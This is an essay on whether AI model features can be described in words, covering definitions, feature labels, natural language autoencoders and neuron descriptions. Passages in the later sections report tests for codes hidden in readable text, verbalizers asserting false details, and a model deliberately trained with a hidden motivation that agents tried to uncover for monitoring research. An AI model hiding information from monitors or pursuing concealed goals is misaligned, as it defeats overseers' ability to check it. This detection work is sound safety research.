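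Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge, despite many attempts to repair the one that *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) undermined. That definition, which many had accepted, says that to know something is to believe it with good reason when it is true. In Gettier's counterexample, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and happens to have ten coins too. The belief is true and Smith has good reason for it, but it isn't knowledge.

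Such failures could just mean that the right definitions are hard to find. Psychologists found a different kind of evidence in how people classify things. People judge that an apple is a fruit faster than they judge that a plum is. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) reports six experiments, which found that people rate members of a category as most typical when they share the most properties with other members and the fewest with other categories. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in each of two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers in the second session. The classical theory is compatible with these results but doesn't explain them.

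Prototype theory holds that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties, with no single property required. But the theory has trouble explaining considered judgments. Most people, including children, think that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. It also has trouble with phrases such as "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", since nobody has a typical example in mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now accept that people use several kinds of mental structure, including prototypes, remembered examples and theories about causes.

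*Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980) did the most to turn cognitive scientists against definitions. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" has a hidden second clause in which Mary is the subject of "die". John and Mary should then seem less closely connected than in "John hit Mary", which has no hidden clause. Speakers rated how closely pairs of words in the sentences were related. This method had detected other hidden differences in structure, but it found none between "kill" and "hit", so Fodor and colleagues concluded that people don't use definitions to understand sentences.

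The philosopher David Pitt (1999, *In defense of definitions*) objected that the differences the test had picked up didn't come from definitions. The test may be unable to detect differences that do. Pitt added that definitions explain why "male father" is redundant, which would otherwise be a brute fact about English. His criticism of the experiment is fair, but his defence doesn't fully save the classical theory. Anything blue is coloured, but there is no further property we can add to "coloured" to get "blue". Pitt therefore accepts that some words have a structured meaning and no definition.

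A concept can be expressed even if it has no definition. English speakers can express the concept of a game because they have the word "game", which they learn from examples. Speakers of a language without such a word would have to use a phrase until they coined or borrowed one, and if Wittgenstein was right, no phrase of reasonable length would cover all games and nothing else. Machine concepts that have no name may be hard to label for the same reason.

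### Defining everything with 65 words

The Natural Semantic Metalanguage of Wierzbicka and Goddard is a bold modern defence of definitions. They hold that 65 basic meanings, including "someone", "want", "know", "bad" and "because", can be combined by a simple grammar to paraphrase every other word in any language. They paraphrase "X lied to Y" roughly as follows: X said something to Y; X knew that it was not true; X said it because X wanted Y to think that it was true; people think it is bad to do this. If every language has words for the basic meanings, the paraphrase should mean the same in all of them.

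Wierzbicka also answered Wittgenstein directly by defining "game". On her account, people play games for pleasure and over some length of time, in a world apart from ordinary life. They know the goals and the rules but not how the game will turn out. Wittgenstein's child who bounces a ball off a wall is therefore playing, but isn't playing a game. Wierzbicka argued that his example works better in German because *Spiel* covers both. Her definition handles the child well, but a footballer who hates the job still plays games, though not for pleasure.

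Von Fintel and Matthewson's survey raised doubts about the list, and critics have also challenged the paraphrases. Paraphrases of everyday nouns such as "cup" run to many lines, and Wierzbicka and Goddard have had to allow some intermediate words, such as "hands", that aren't on the list. The method works worst for colours. Wierzbicka explains "blue" partly by saying that blue things can make people think of the sky, which gives an example of blue but doesn't settle whether turquoise counts.

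### All the right inputs and no others

Researchers judge a feature's label by the standard the classical theory set for definitions. The label should fit all the inputs that activate the feature, and only those. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. A label with perfect recall states a necessary condition for the feature to activate, and one with perfect precision states a sufficient condition.

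Suppose researchers check 10,000 excerpts and the concession feature activates on 100 of them. The last column gives each label's expected accuracy on a detection test in which half the excerpts activate the feature and half are drawn at random from those that don't.

| Label | Excerpts it fits | Feature active on | Precision | Recall | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Admitting a fault before recommending something" | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
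| "Conceding a small point in order to defend a larger one" | 95 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| "Contrast between opinions" | 800 | 90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The vaguest label gets the best detection score. It wrongly fits 710 of the 9,900 inactive excerpts, but that is only about 7%, so a balanced test hardly penalises it. Its precision on such a test would be 0.93 instead of 0.11. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues with working out this bias towards recall. They addressed it by using inactive excerpts close in meaning to the active ones.

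The labels that language models write tend to be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. The models mainly see the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so their labels can leave out the weaker ones. The precision would probably be lower on ordinary text, where most features are rarely active.

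Even a label with good precision and recall may fit more than one feature. McCann examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models. The experts had used only 235 labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some of this overlap is harmless, because those features came from both models and many layers. But the experts noted that some of the 101 respond mainly in algebra or in scientific writing, which the label leaves out. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

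McCann proposes testing a label on texts that activate only one of two similar features. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. This test requires more than the classical theory did, since a definition of "bachelor" only has to separate bachelors from everyone else.

### Labels written as formulas

One way to make labels more exact is to write them in a formal language. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for a network that recognises scenes in photographs:

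1. They took images in which people had marked every object, part and colour, using 1,105 concepts in all.
2. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of image points where its value was highest.
3. They scored each concept by its overlap with the neuron (points where both are present, out of points where either is).
4. They joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, kept the ten best formulas, and repeated this until the formulas contained ten concepts.

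The average overlap rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for the longest formulas, which still left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. The second label in the table above would score 0.70 on the same measure. One neuron had the label "bullring" when only one concept was allowed. Its longer formula included tennis courts, baseball fields, volleyball courts and several other places, but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to detect most kinds of sports ground.

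A formula such as "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" is close to the list of alternatives that Wittgenstein dismissed. It may fit a neuron without showing why those things belong together. Mu and Andreas saw that this neuron detected vertical rails, which their list of concepts did not include. In a random sample of 128 neurons, they judged 88 meaningful, and 28 of those had a recognisable pattern behind concepts that seemed unrelated. *SAEVerbalizer* instructed its judging model to accept a list only if its items shared one property.

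Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The neurons with the best-fitting formulas tended to be active when the network was wrong. One neuron pushed the network towards "contradiction" if the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't, a rule that is easy to write down but too crude for the task.

Later work addressed two limits of the method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the formulas from a neuron's highest values to its lower ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaced the search, which could miss the best formula, with one that always finds it. But even the best formula can only combine concepts on the list, so it can't include vertical rails if nobody has marked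 them.

For language models, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a label language after surveying thousands of features. It has four main parts:

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything of a certain kind | "red" or "blue", for the field of colours |
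| Context | A pattern within a certain subject | "a blue state" but not "blue skies", for colours in politics |

Labels can put parts in sequence, allow alternatives or make a part optional. For example, the label for a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label features in this language and in ordinary prose, using two prose methods and three sets of features. They describe the formal labels as on par with prose. Their averages are less favourable, because the better prose method scored higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. These are some of the results for one set of features from Google's Gemma 2 2B:

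| Test | Better prose method | Formal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature) | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Clarity penalises labels that are too broad, while the other two tests penalise labels that are too narrow. The formal labels therefore seem to miss cases more often than they include wrong ones. Some of the gap may arise because the scorer had only a short description of the new language and a few examples.

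The formal labels were also shorter and more consistent. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for the better prose method. When the explainer labelled the same feature again from different excerpts, it produced an identical label 34% of the time with the formal method and never with that prose method. This consistency makes duplicate features easier to find, although by McCann's standard two features with the same label are a problem.

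Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to read feature labels and write phrases that should activate each feature, along with a near miss that shouldn't. The experts did as well or better with formal labels than with prose labels on 9 of 12 features. For a feature that responded to "expected to", the prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant thought anticipation was required and wrote, as a near miss, a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means. That sentence activated the feature strongly. Prose did better on a feature for days of the week in full sentences, because the formal label led people to write just "Monday".

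The formal notation is less exact than it looks because the words inside the brackets are ordinary English. For example, a label for the concession feature might be a field for admissions followed by "but". That label would also match "I confess that I took the money, but I've already spent it", where the speaker isn't defending anything. We could restrict the label to the context "defending a larger point", but the formal label would then contain the prose label, with the same unclear boundaries.

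### Whether rules are the wrong goal

Demichelis (2024; in English 2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that looking for exact rules in a neural network is a mistake. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by producing a plucked rooster. Demichelis attributes such failures to how language works. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that people learn words by using them in particular situations, and that any rule for applying a word needs another rule for applying the rule. Engineers trained neural networks on examples because they couldn't write down rules for telling cats from dogs, so Demichelis concludes that it makes little sense to then look for the rule in the network.

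This argument is about AI systems in general and only partly applies to features. A network trained on examples can still learn a simple rule. Boggust and colleagues describe two features that respond to the word "Advertisement", and a one-word label seems to be enough for them. A feature also has a definite value on every text, including borderline cases. Demichelis accepts that we could see every step of a network's calculation, but doubts that this would amount to understanding it. The argument is a good reason not to expect a short, exact label for every feature, but it isn't a reason to stop looking for such labels.

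The regress of rules also applies to prose labels and everyday instructions, yet people manage with both. Wittgenstein points out that "Stand roughly there" can be a good instruction, and that a pace was a usable measure before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres. He thought we can draw a sharp boundary around a concept for a special purpose, but don't need one to use the concept. Likewise, a label only has to predict a feature well enough for what somebody wants to do with it. Demichelis could agree, since he calls interpretation makeshift but not useless.

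By that standard, the label "admitting a fault before recommending something" is good enough for someone collecting textbook examples of concessions, since the feature is active on 36 of the 40 excerpts the label fits. It isn't good enough for someone who plans to switch the feature off, because it misses 64 of the 100 excerpts on which the feature is active. The label "conceding a small point in order to defend a larger one" misses 20 of them. If those 20 have something in common, one more clause may cover them. If they share only overlapping similarities, as games do, each new clause will cover just a few.

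## How many words an internal state takes

For some features, a researcher might never finish adding clauses to the label. Mathematics can partly settle whether an exact description always exists and how long it must be.

### More facts than sentences

English has infinitely many sentences, but each is a finite string of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. Someone could therefore list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and would reach any given sentence after finitely many steps. Mathematicians call a collection countable if such a list exists.

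The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, are not countable. Georg Cantor's proof starts from any list of numbers between 0 and 1. Using only the digits 4 and 5, one can write a decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. This decimal differs from every number on the list, so no list is complete.

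Hofweber uses this to argue that some facts are ineffable. For each real number, there is a distinct fact that it is a real number, so there are uncountably many such facts. People have only countably many sentences and, by similar reasoning, only countably many types of thought. English has expressions for √2 and the cube root of ten, but most real numbers have no expression of their own. It seems to follow that people can't state or even think most of these facts.

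Katz answered arguments of this kind by saying that propositions are the meanings of sentences, so there can't be more propositions than sentence meanings, however many facts there are.

The answer protects the principle but makes it much less interesting, because if most facts about real numbers have no proposition, the principle no longer implies that language can describe the whole world. The answer also fits badly with Katz's other description of propositions as all the thoughts that are possible in principle. According to Enos, Katz held that creatures cleverer than people could use English or French to express thoughts beyond human grasp. But a creature that could hold any infinite decimal in mind would have thoughts that no English sentence expresses. Katz would have to deny that such a creature is possible, though he himself had complained that limits without evidence are arbitrary.

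Words whose meaning depends on context offer another reply to the argument, because one sentence can then express many facts. A speaker who points to a stick can say "The length of this stick in metres is a real number", and if lengths vary continuously, that sentence could express uncountably many facts on different occasions. Hofweber doubts that such words help much with real numbers in general. He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on whether they help. However many facts people can express, some set has more members than that, and for each member there is the fact that it belongs to the set. People still can't express most of those facts.

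Hofweber nevertheless thinks there are good, though not conclusive, reasons to reject the argument. It assumes that propositions exist independently of our language, so that we can compare their number with the number of sentences. On the alternative view, which he calls internalism, words like "something" and "everything" can work as shorthand. "John said something" then means that John said that it is raining, or that snow is white, or anything else we can express with a sentence of our language. "Every proposition is effable" becomes a very long list of statements joined by "and", one for each sentence of our language, and all of them are true.

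Hofweber admits that this can look like a cheap trick. It also needs refining, because the word "it" in "John said that it is pink" could stand for anything. He therefore allows sentences to contain blanks that any object can fill, so "*x* is a real number" covers every fact in the counting argument. A fact counts as effable if people could express it once they had names for the objects involved. By this standard, the counting argument shows that there are more objects than sentences, but not that there is a kind of fact people can't express.

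Activations meet this standard easily, because a researcher can print the numbers and say "The activation is this." But nobody would learn from that what the model was doing, so for interpretability the more useful question is how long a description in ordinary words would have to be.

### The length of an exact description

The counting argument doesn't apply to the states of a computer, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Suppose that a model's activations have 4,096 numbers each, which is a common size, and that the computer uses 16 bits for each number. One activation then takes up

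4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible activations, a finite number with 19,729 digits. We could number them all, and English has a name for every whole number, so as patterns of bits they are at worst de facto ineffable, like the distances between grains of sand.

The minimum length of a prose description depends on how much information English text carries. At one bit per character, a common rough estimate, there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible English passages of *n* characters. To give every activation its own passage, the passages have to be 65,536 characters long, which is about 10,900 words if a word takes up six characters including the space. Reading one would take about three quarters of an hour, and it would cover a single activation, from one layer at one token.

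Ordinary English carries few bits per character because it is predictable. If any string of the 26 letters and the space were allowed, each character could carry log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, and the same activation would fit into about 2,300 "words" of gibberish. Rewarding a system for packing information into a short text therefore also gives it a reason to stop writing English.

These figures are minimum lengths. The calculation treats each passage as an arbitrary label, like a serial number, so a passage about a fishing trip might stand for an activation that has nothing to do with fish. A reader would need a codebook to interpret it, and a description that readers could understand without one would have to be longer.

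Many activations need far fewer words than this, because the model computes each one from the text it has processed so far. Anyone with a copy of the model can recreate an activation by running the model on the same text, so quoting a 300-word prompt describes the activation exactly in 300 words. But the quotation doesn't explain how the model has interpreted the prompt, which is what a researcher wants to know.

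### The length of an approximate description

Labels don't have to be exact, and allowing some error saves a great deal of text. For a number drawn from a normal distribution, information theory gives the smallest number of bits that an ideal description needs:

bits per number = ½ log₂(variance ÷ error)

The variance is the average squared distance of the number from its mean, and the error is its average squared distance from the value a reader would recover from the description. If the description accounts for three quarters of the variance, the error is the remaining quarter, and the description needs ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. For 4,096 numbers, that is 4,096 bits, or about 700 words.

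| Share of variance that the description accounts for | Bits per number | Bits per activation | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 1,509 | 250 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 2,707 | 450 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 4,096 | 680 |
| 0.90 | 1.66 | 6,803 | 1,130 |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 13,607 | 2,270 |
| Exact copy | 16 | 65,536 | 10,920 |

The calculation assumes that the 4,096 numbers are independent and normally distributed. If some can be partly predicted from others, or if they follow another distribution with the same variance, an ideal description needs fewer bits. The assumption about English instead makes the word count too low, because no real writer uses every bit that prose could carry.

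Sparse autoencoders suggest similar lengths. The one with about 131,000 directions typically used fewer than 60 at once. Specifying 60 of them takes about 750 bits, which ideal prose could carry in 125 words. Listing them with a ten-word label for each would take 600 words, because the labels spare the reader from memorising all 131,000 directions. Neither word count includes how strongly each direction is present.

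Variance doesn't measure how much a direction affects the model's behavior. A direction that accounts for a tiny share of the variance could determine whether the model answers a question or refuses, and a description could score 0.9 without mentioning it.

### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, let researchers measure how much of an activation a page of English can convey. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built each autoencoder from two modified copies of the model being studied.

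The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder. The researchers rescale the activation and substitute it for the placeholder's list of numbers. The verbalizer then writes a text of under 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text, and a simple learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

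Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's guess, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. To make the results easier to compare, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. They first rescale all activations to the same length, so the measure ignores their original size.

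Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts. The explained variance rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more training than the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 specialised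 chips.

This is better than we would expect from the table above. At about four characters per token, 500 tokens of ordinary English carry about 2,000 bits, enough to capture only half the variance of 4,096 independent numbers. The models in these experiments probably have activations at least that wide. The numbers in a real activation must therefore be far from independent, so that a few phrases about topic and genre account for much of the activation. The verbalizer's clipped fragments may also carry more information per character than ordinary prose.

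Explaining more of the variance doesn't necessarily make the text much more informative to a reader. Five tests measured whether the text conveyed things the activation was likely to contain. Results improved during training, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

### A text that only a model has to read

Training rewards the verbalizer only for what the reconstructor, a language model, can recover of the activation from the verbalizer's text. The reconstructor began as a copy of the model under study, so text that resembles the original input tends to put it into a similar state. This helps it recover the activation's 4,096 numbers in a way no person could.

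The reconstruction loss does not require the text to be readable, so readability depends on the first training stage and the penalty for drift. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as explained variance rose. Even with both safeguards, writing quality declined steadily over training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readable text hid a code. Shuffling its bullet points, paraphrasing its sentences and translating it into French each lowered the explained variance only slightly. Condensing it to two or three sentences lowered the variance far more, as expected when information is lost. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mainly on what the words mean and not on their exact arrangement. The tests would be less likely to catch words that models treat as synonyms and people don't, since a model that paraphrases the text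 might treat them as synonyms too.

The second danger is that the verbalizer might simply copy the input. Its text sometimes quotes the input word for word, but the activations came from inputs longer than 500 tokens, so the verbalizer could not have copied everything.

Much of what the verbalizer writes is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in texts from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder and compare them with the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but also referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about the theme were right more often than names, and names more often than quotations or other details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

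One reason may be that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the subject hurt it more than deleting an irrelevant one. The title of the wrong Korean chronicle probably still puts the reconstructor closer to the right activation than no title would, though it would misinform a person who trusted it. These trends were noisy, so the reconstruction error is only a weak check on any single claim.

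Researchers trust a claim more when it appears in the texts for several neighbouring tokens, and such claims were more likely to be true. During training, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbalizer's texts kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any. This suggested that the training data might contain prompts translated into English with their replies left in the original language, and the researchers later found such data.

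Those checks only work for claims about the input. Claims about what the model is "thinking" have no original text to compare with, so researchers test them by changing the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text, replacing rabbits with mice and carrots with cheese, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house".

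This shows that the text identified something that affected the output, but the control was crude. The researchers estimated that the steering worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement reliably produced "mouse", but only with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had found the model planning its rhyme.

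In another experiment, the prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model in the same way, odd numbers became much more common than after random steering of the same kind. This is stronger evidence because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur when the researchers used the model through its public interface.

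Anthropic also tested whether the texts help AI agents investigate a model. It trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which the agents had to uncover without seeing the training data. Agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

The method takes a lot of compute because it generates so much text. A 10,000-token transcript would yield up to five million tokens of explanation for one layer, about the length of forty novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer than that impractical and suggest using AI agents to search and summarise the results.

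### Short descriptions of single neurons

Other researchers have recently gone back to describing neurons one at a time. This looked like a poor choice in 2023, when OpenAI's project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative values separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the share depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response must be before it is ignored.

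Goodfire's companion study tested descriptions directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for any given token. They had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a description of each. Other models then used the descriptions in three tests:

- Detection: a judge predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
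- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's value at each token from the description. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Writing: a model used the description to write text that made the neuron respond more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

Random text makes detection easy, which is how the vague label "contrast between opinions" scored 0.91 in the concession example. A description could pass the writing test by capturing what activates the neuron most strongly, yet miss many of the neuron's other responses. Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because it weights each mistake by how much it harms the model's predictions.

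The simulation result covers only strong responses, which is where the model depends on a neuron most. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This small increase suggests that a description can reasonably leave out weak responses, but it is an average over ordinary text, and weak responses could still matter a good deal in the rare cases that a safety researcher cares about.

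A description of an activation can also be long even when the description of each neuron is short. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, keeping the strongest 7.8% would leave 780. At ten words each, describing them would take 7,800 words for one token at one layer. A researcher who knows which neurons to look at could use a much shorter list, but choosing those neurons is part of the work.

A description may also fail because it describes the wrong thing. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about password cracking and the Gospels, which look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John" to the model's output, for the password tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron responds didn't mention the name. Across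 the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure measures how mixed a neuron's contributions are, and doesn't show that a short phrase would predict them.

The descriptions already have practical uses. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text using neurons chosen partly by their automated descriptions. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

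Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools that produce text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team was shifting from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A complete account has proved difficult, but turning internal activity into text is practical enough that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

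## Whether a description nobody can take in counts as understanding

A complete description can be too long to read even when it describes something as simple as the number 1, which small children understand. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, defined the number in a footnote to a 1956 book. They estimated that writing the definition out in the basic notation of their theory would take tens of thousands of symbols. Mathias (1999) calculated in *The ineffable name of 1* that it would take 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus more than a trillion links between them, enough to fill over a million books of a thousand pages each.

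### The number 1 written out in full

The length comes from how Bourbaki handled the phrase "there exists". Their notation has a symbol, τ, that turns a description into a name for some object that fits it, if there is one. To write out "there exists an x such that R", where R is any statement about x, one replaces every x in R with such a name, and the name itself contains the whole of R. If R has L symbols and x occurs k times, the result has

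L × (k + 1)

symbols. In an example of Mathias's, R has 50 symbols, and x occurs in it twice and y five times. "There exists a y such that R" then has 50 × 6 = 300 symbols, and x now occurs 12 times. Adding "there exists an x" in front gives 300 × 13 = 3,900. In the opposite order, the same steps give 150 symbols and then 2,400, although the two statements are equivalent. A few more layers lead to trillions. In the 1970 edition, Bourbaki defined ordered pairs instead of treating them as basic, and the definition of 1 grew to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols. Mathias had put it at 2 × 10⁷³ until the logician Robert Solovay (1998) computed the length with a program.

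Hardly any of this length comes from the number 1 itself. Mathias points out that another definition in the same notation, roughly "a set with a member that equals all its members", takes only 176 symbols. So a feature with an enormous label may still be simple, and the explainer may have put the label together badly.

Mathematicians can use Bourbaki's definition because nobody writes it out. In its usual form it is one line long and relies on terms such as "ordered pair", which readers have already learned. A small calculation shows how much such terms save. Suppose a dictionary defines a word using six others, defines each of those using six more, and continues for five levels until it reaches basic words. Written out in basic words, the definition has

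6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776

words, which is about half an hour of reading. But if the dictionary uses the same six words throughout each level, in different arrangements, the reader needs only 25 definitions of six words each, or 150 words in all. After that, the reader can work with the six words at the top.

Ordinary labels depend on terms readers already know. "Conceding a small point in order to defend a larger one" is short because readers know what it is to concede and to defend. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about the word "house". Without it, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". If a model builds a feature out of other features that have no names, an explainer has to describe those too, and the label grows as quickly as the dictionary entry.

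### How much a person can take in

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. For positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A castled king behind its pawns takes up about as much short-term memory for a master as a single piece does for a beginner. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, possibly because familiar groups turn up there by chance.

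A chunk works much like a term someone knows so well that they no longer need its definition. The length of description a person can take in therefore depends on what they already know. A label no researcher can take in today might be readable after years of work on the same model, because the researchers would have learned the model's recurring patterns.

Practice may not help equally with every concept. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman measured how hard people find it to learn a category from examples, and compared this with the length of the shortest logical formula for the category. To see how the measure works, take eight objects that are large or small, black or white, and round or square. Each of these concepts picks out four of them:

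| Concept | Shortest formula | Properties mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 |
| Colour matched to shape | (black and round) or (white and square) | 4 |
| An odd number of the properties large, black and round | (large and ((black and round) or (white and square))) or (small and ((black and square) or (white and round))) | 10 |

Feldman found that people made more mistakes when the formula was longer. Formula length and a tendency to do better on categories with few members together accounted for about half of the variation in performance. Ronaldo Vigo later showed that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible, so the exact fit is uncertain. But psychologists had already found in 1961 that people learn concepts like those in the table in the order shown.

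The concept at the bottom of the table also has a short English description, given in the first column. Anyone who reads it can sort the objects without a mistake, while people who see only examples struggle. The phrase "odd number" replaces a long formula, if somebody thinks of it. But Feldman's objects had only three or four properties, and a feature in a language model may depend on far more. If no short term like "odd number" exists for such a feature, there is little reason to expect people to learn it from examples.

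### Rival accounts of understanding

Suppose a feature has an accurate label, but the label is four hundred pages of conditions and exceptions. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, so they would also disagree about whether a researcher with this label understands the feature.

Understanding something takes more than having a true account of it. Someone who owns a physics textbook in a language they can't read has a true account of physics but doesn't understand it. The philosopher Michael Strevens therefore requires that the person grasp the correct explanation, but we then need an account of what grasping is.

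By James Woodward's more practical test, a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The long label passes easily, because a language model can search its four hundred pages to find out, for example, whether the feature would still respond if someone else made the concession. By Alison Hills's stricter standard, someone who understands why something is so can draw the conclusions for themselves, including in new cases. A researcher who has to look up every answer fails this standard, while one who has learned a good summary would meet it in most cases but not in the exceptions.

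Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression. On his account, people understand something better when they can recover more useful information about it while keeping less in mind. The long label compresses a record of the feature's values on millions of texts, but it is still far too long to keep in mind. His account also explains why nobody would understand the number 1 better after reading Bourbaki's definition in full, since the full version adds nothing to the one-line version.

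Finally, perhaps no single person needs to understand the whole label. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, and argued that people can know things on evidence that only others have. Likewise, a hundred researchers could each read four pages of the label. This would work if the label were a list of unrelated phrases, but it would work badly if an exception on page 300 changed the meaning of a rule on page 12, because nobody would have read both. Giving the whole label to a language model solves that problem, but the researchers then have to trust one model about another, and they often wanted the label because they distrust models.

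*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this dispute by defining interpretability relative to a particular user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It requires that the model and the user agree on what each concept means, that the concepts determine the model's output, and that the model combine them only in ways the user can follow. Its example of a failure is a rule that joins a thousand conditions with "and", which is well defined but which nobody can use. The user may also be another AI, so a four-hundred-page label could make a feature interpretable for the language model that scores the label but not for the researcher who asked for it.

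### Complete descriptions that explain little

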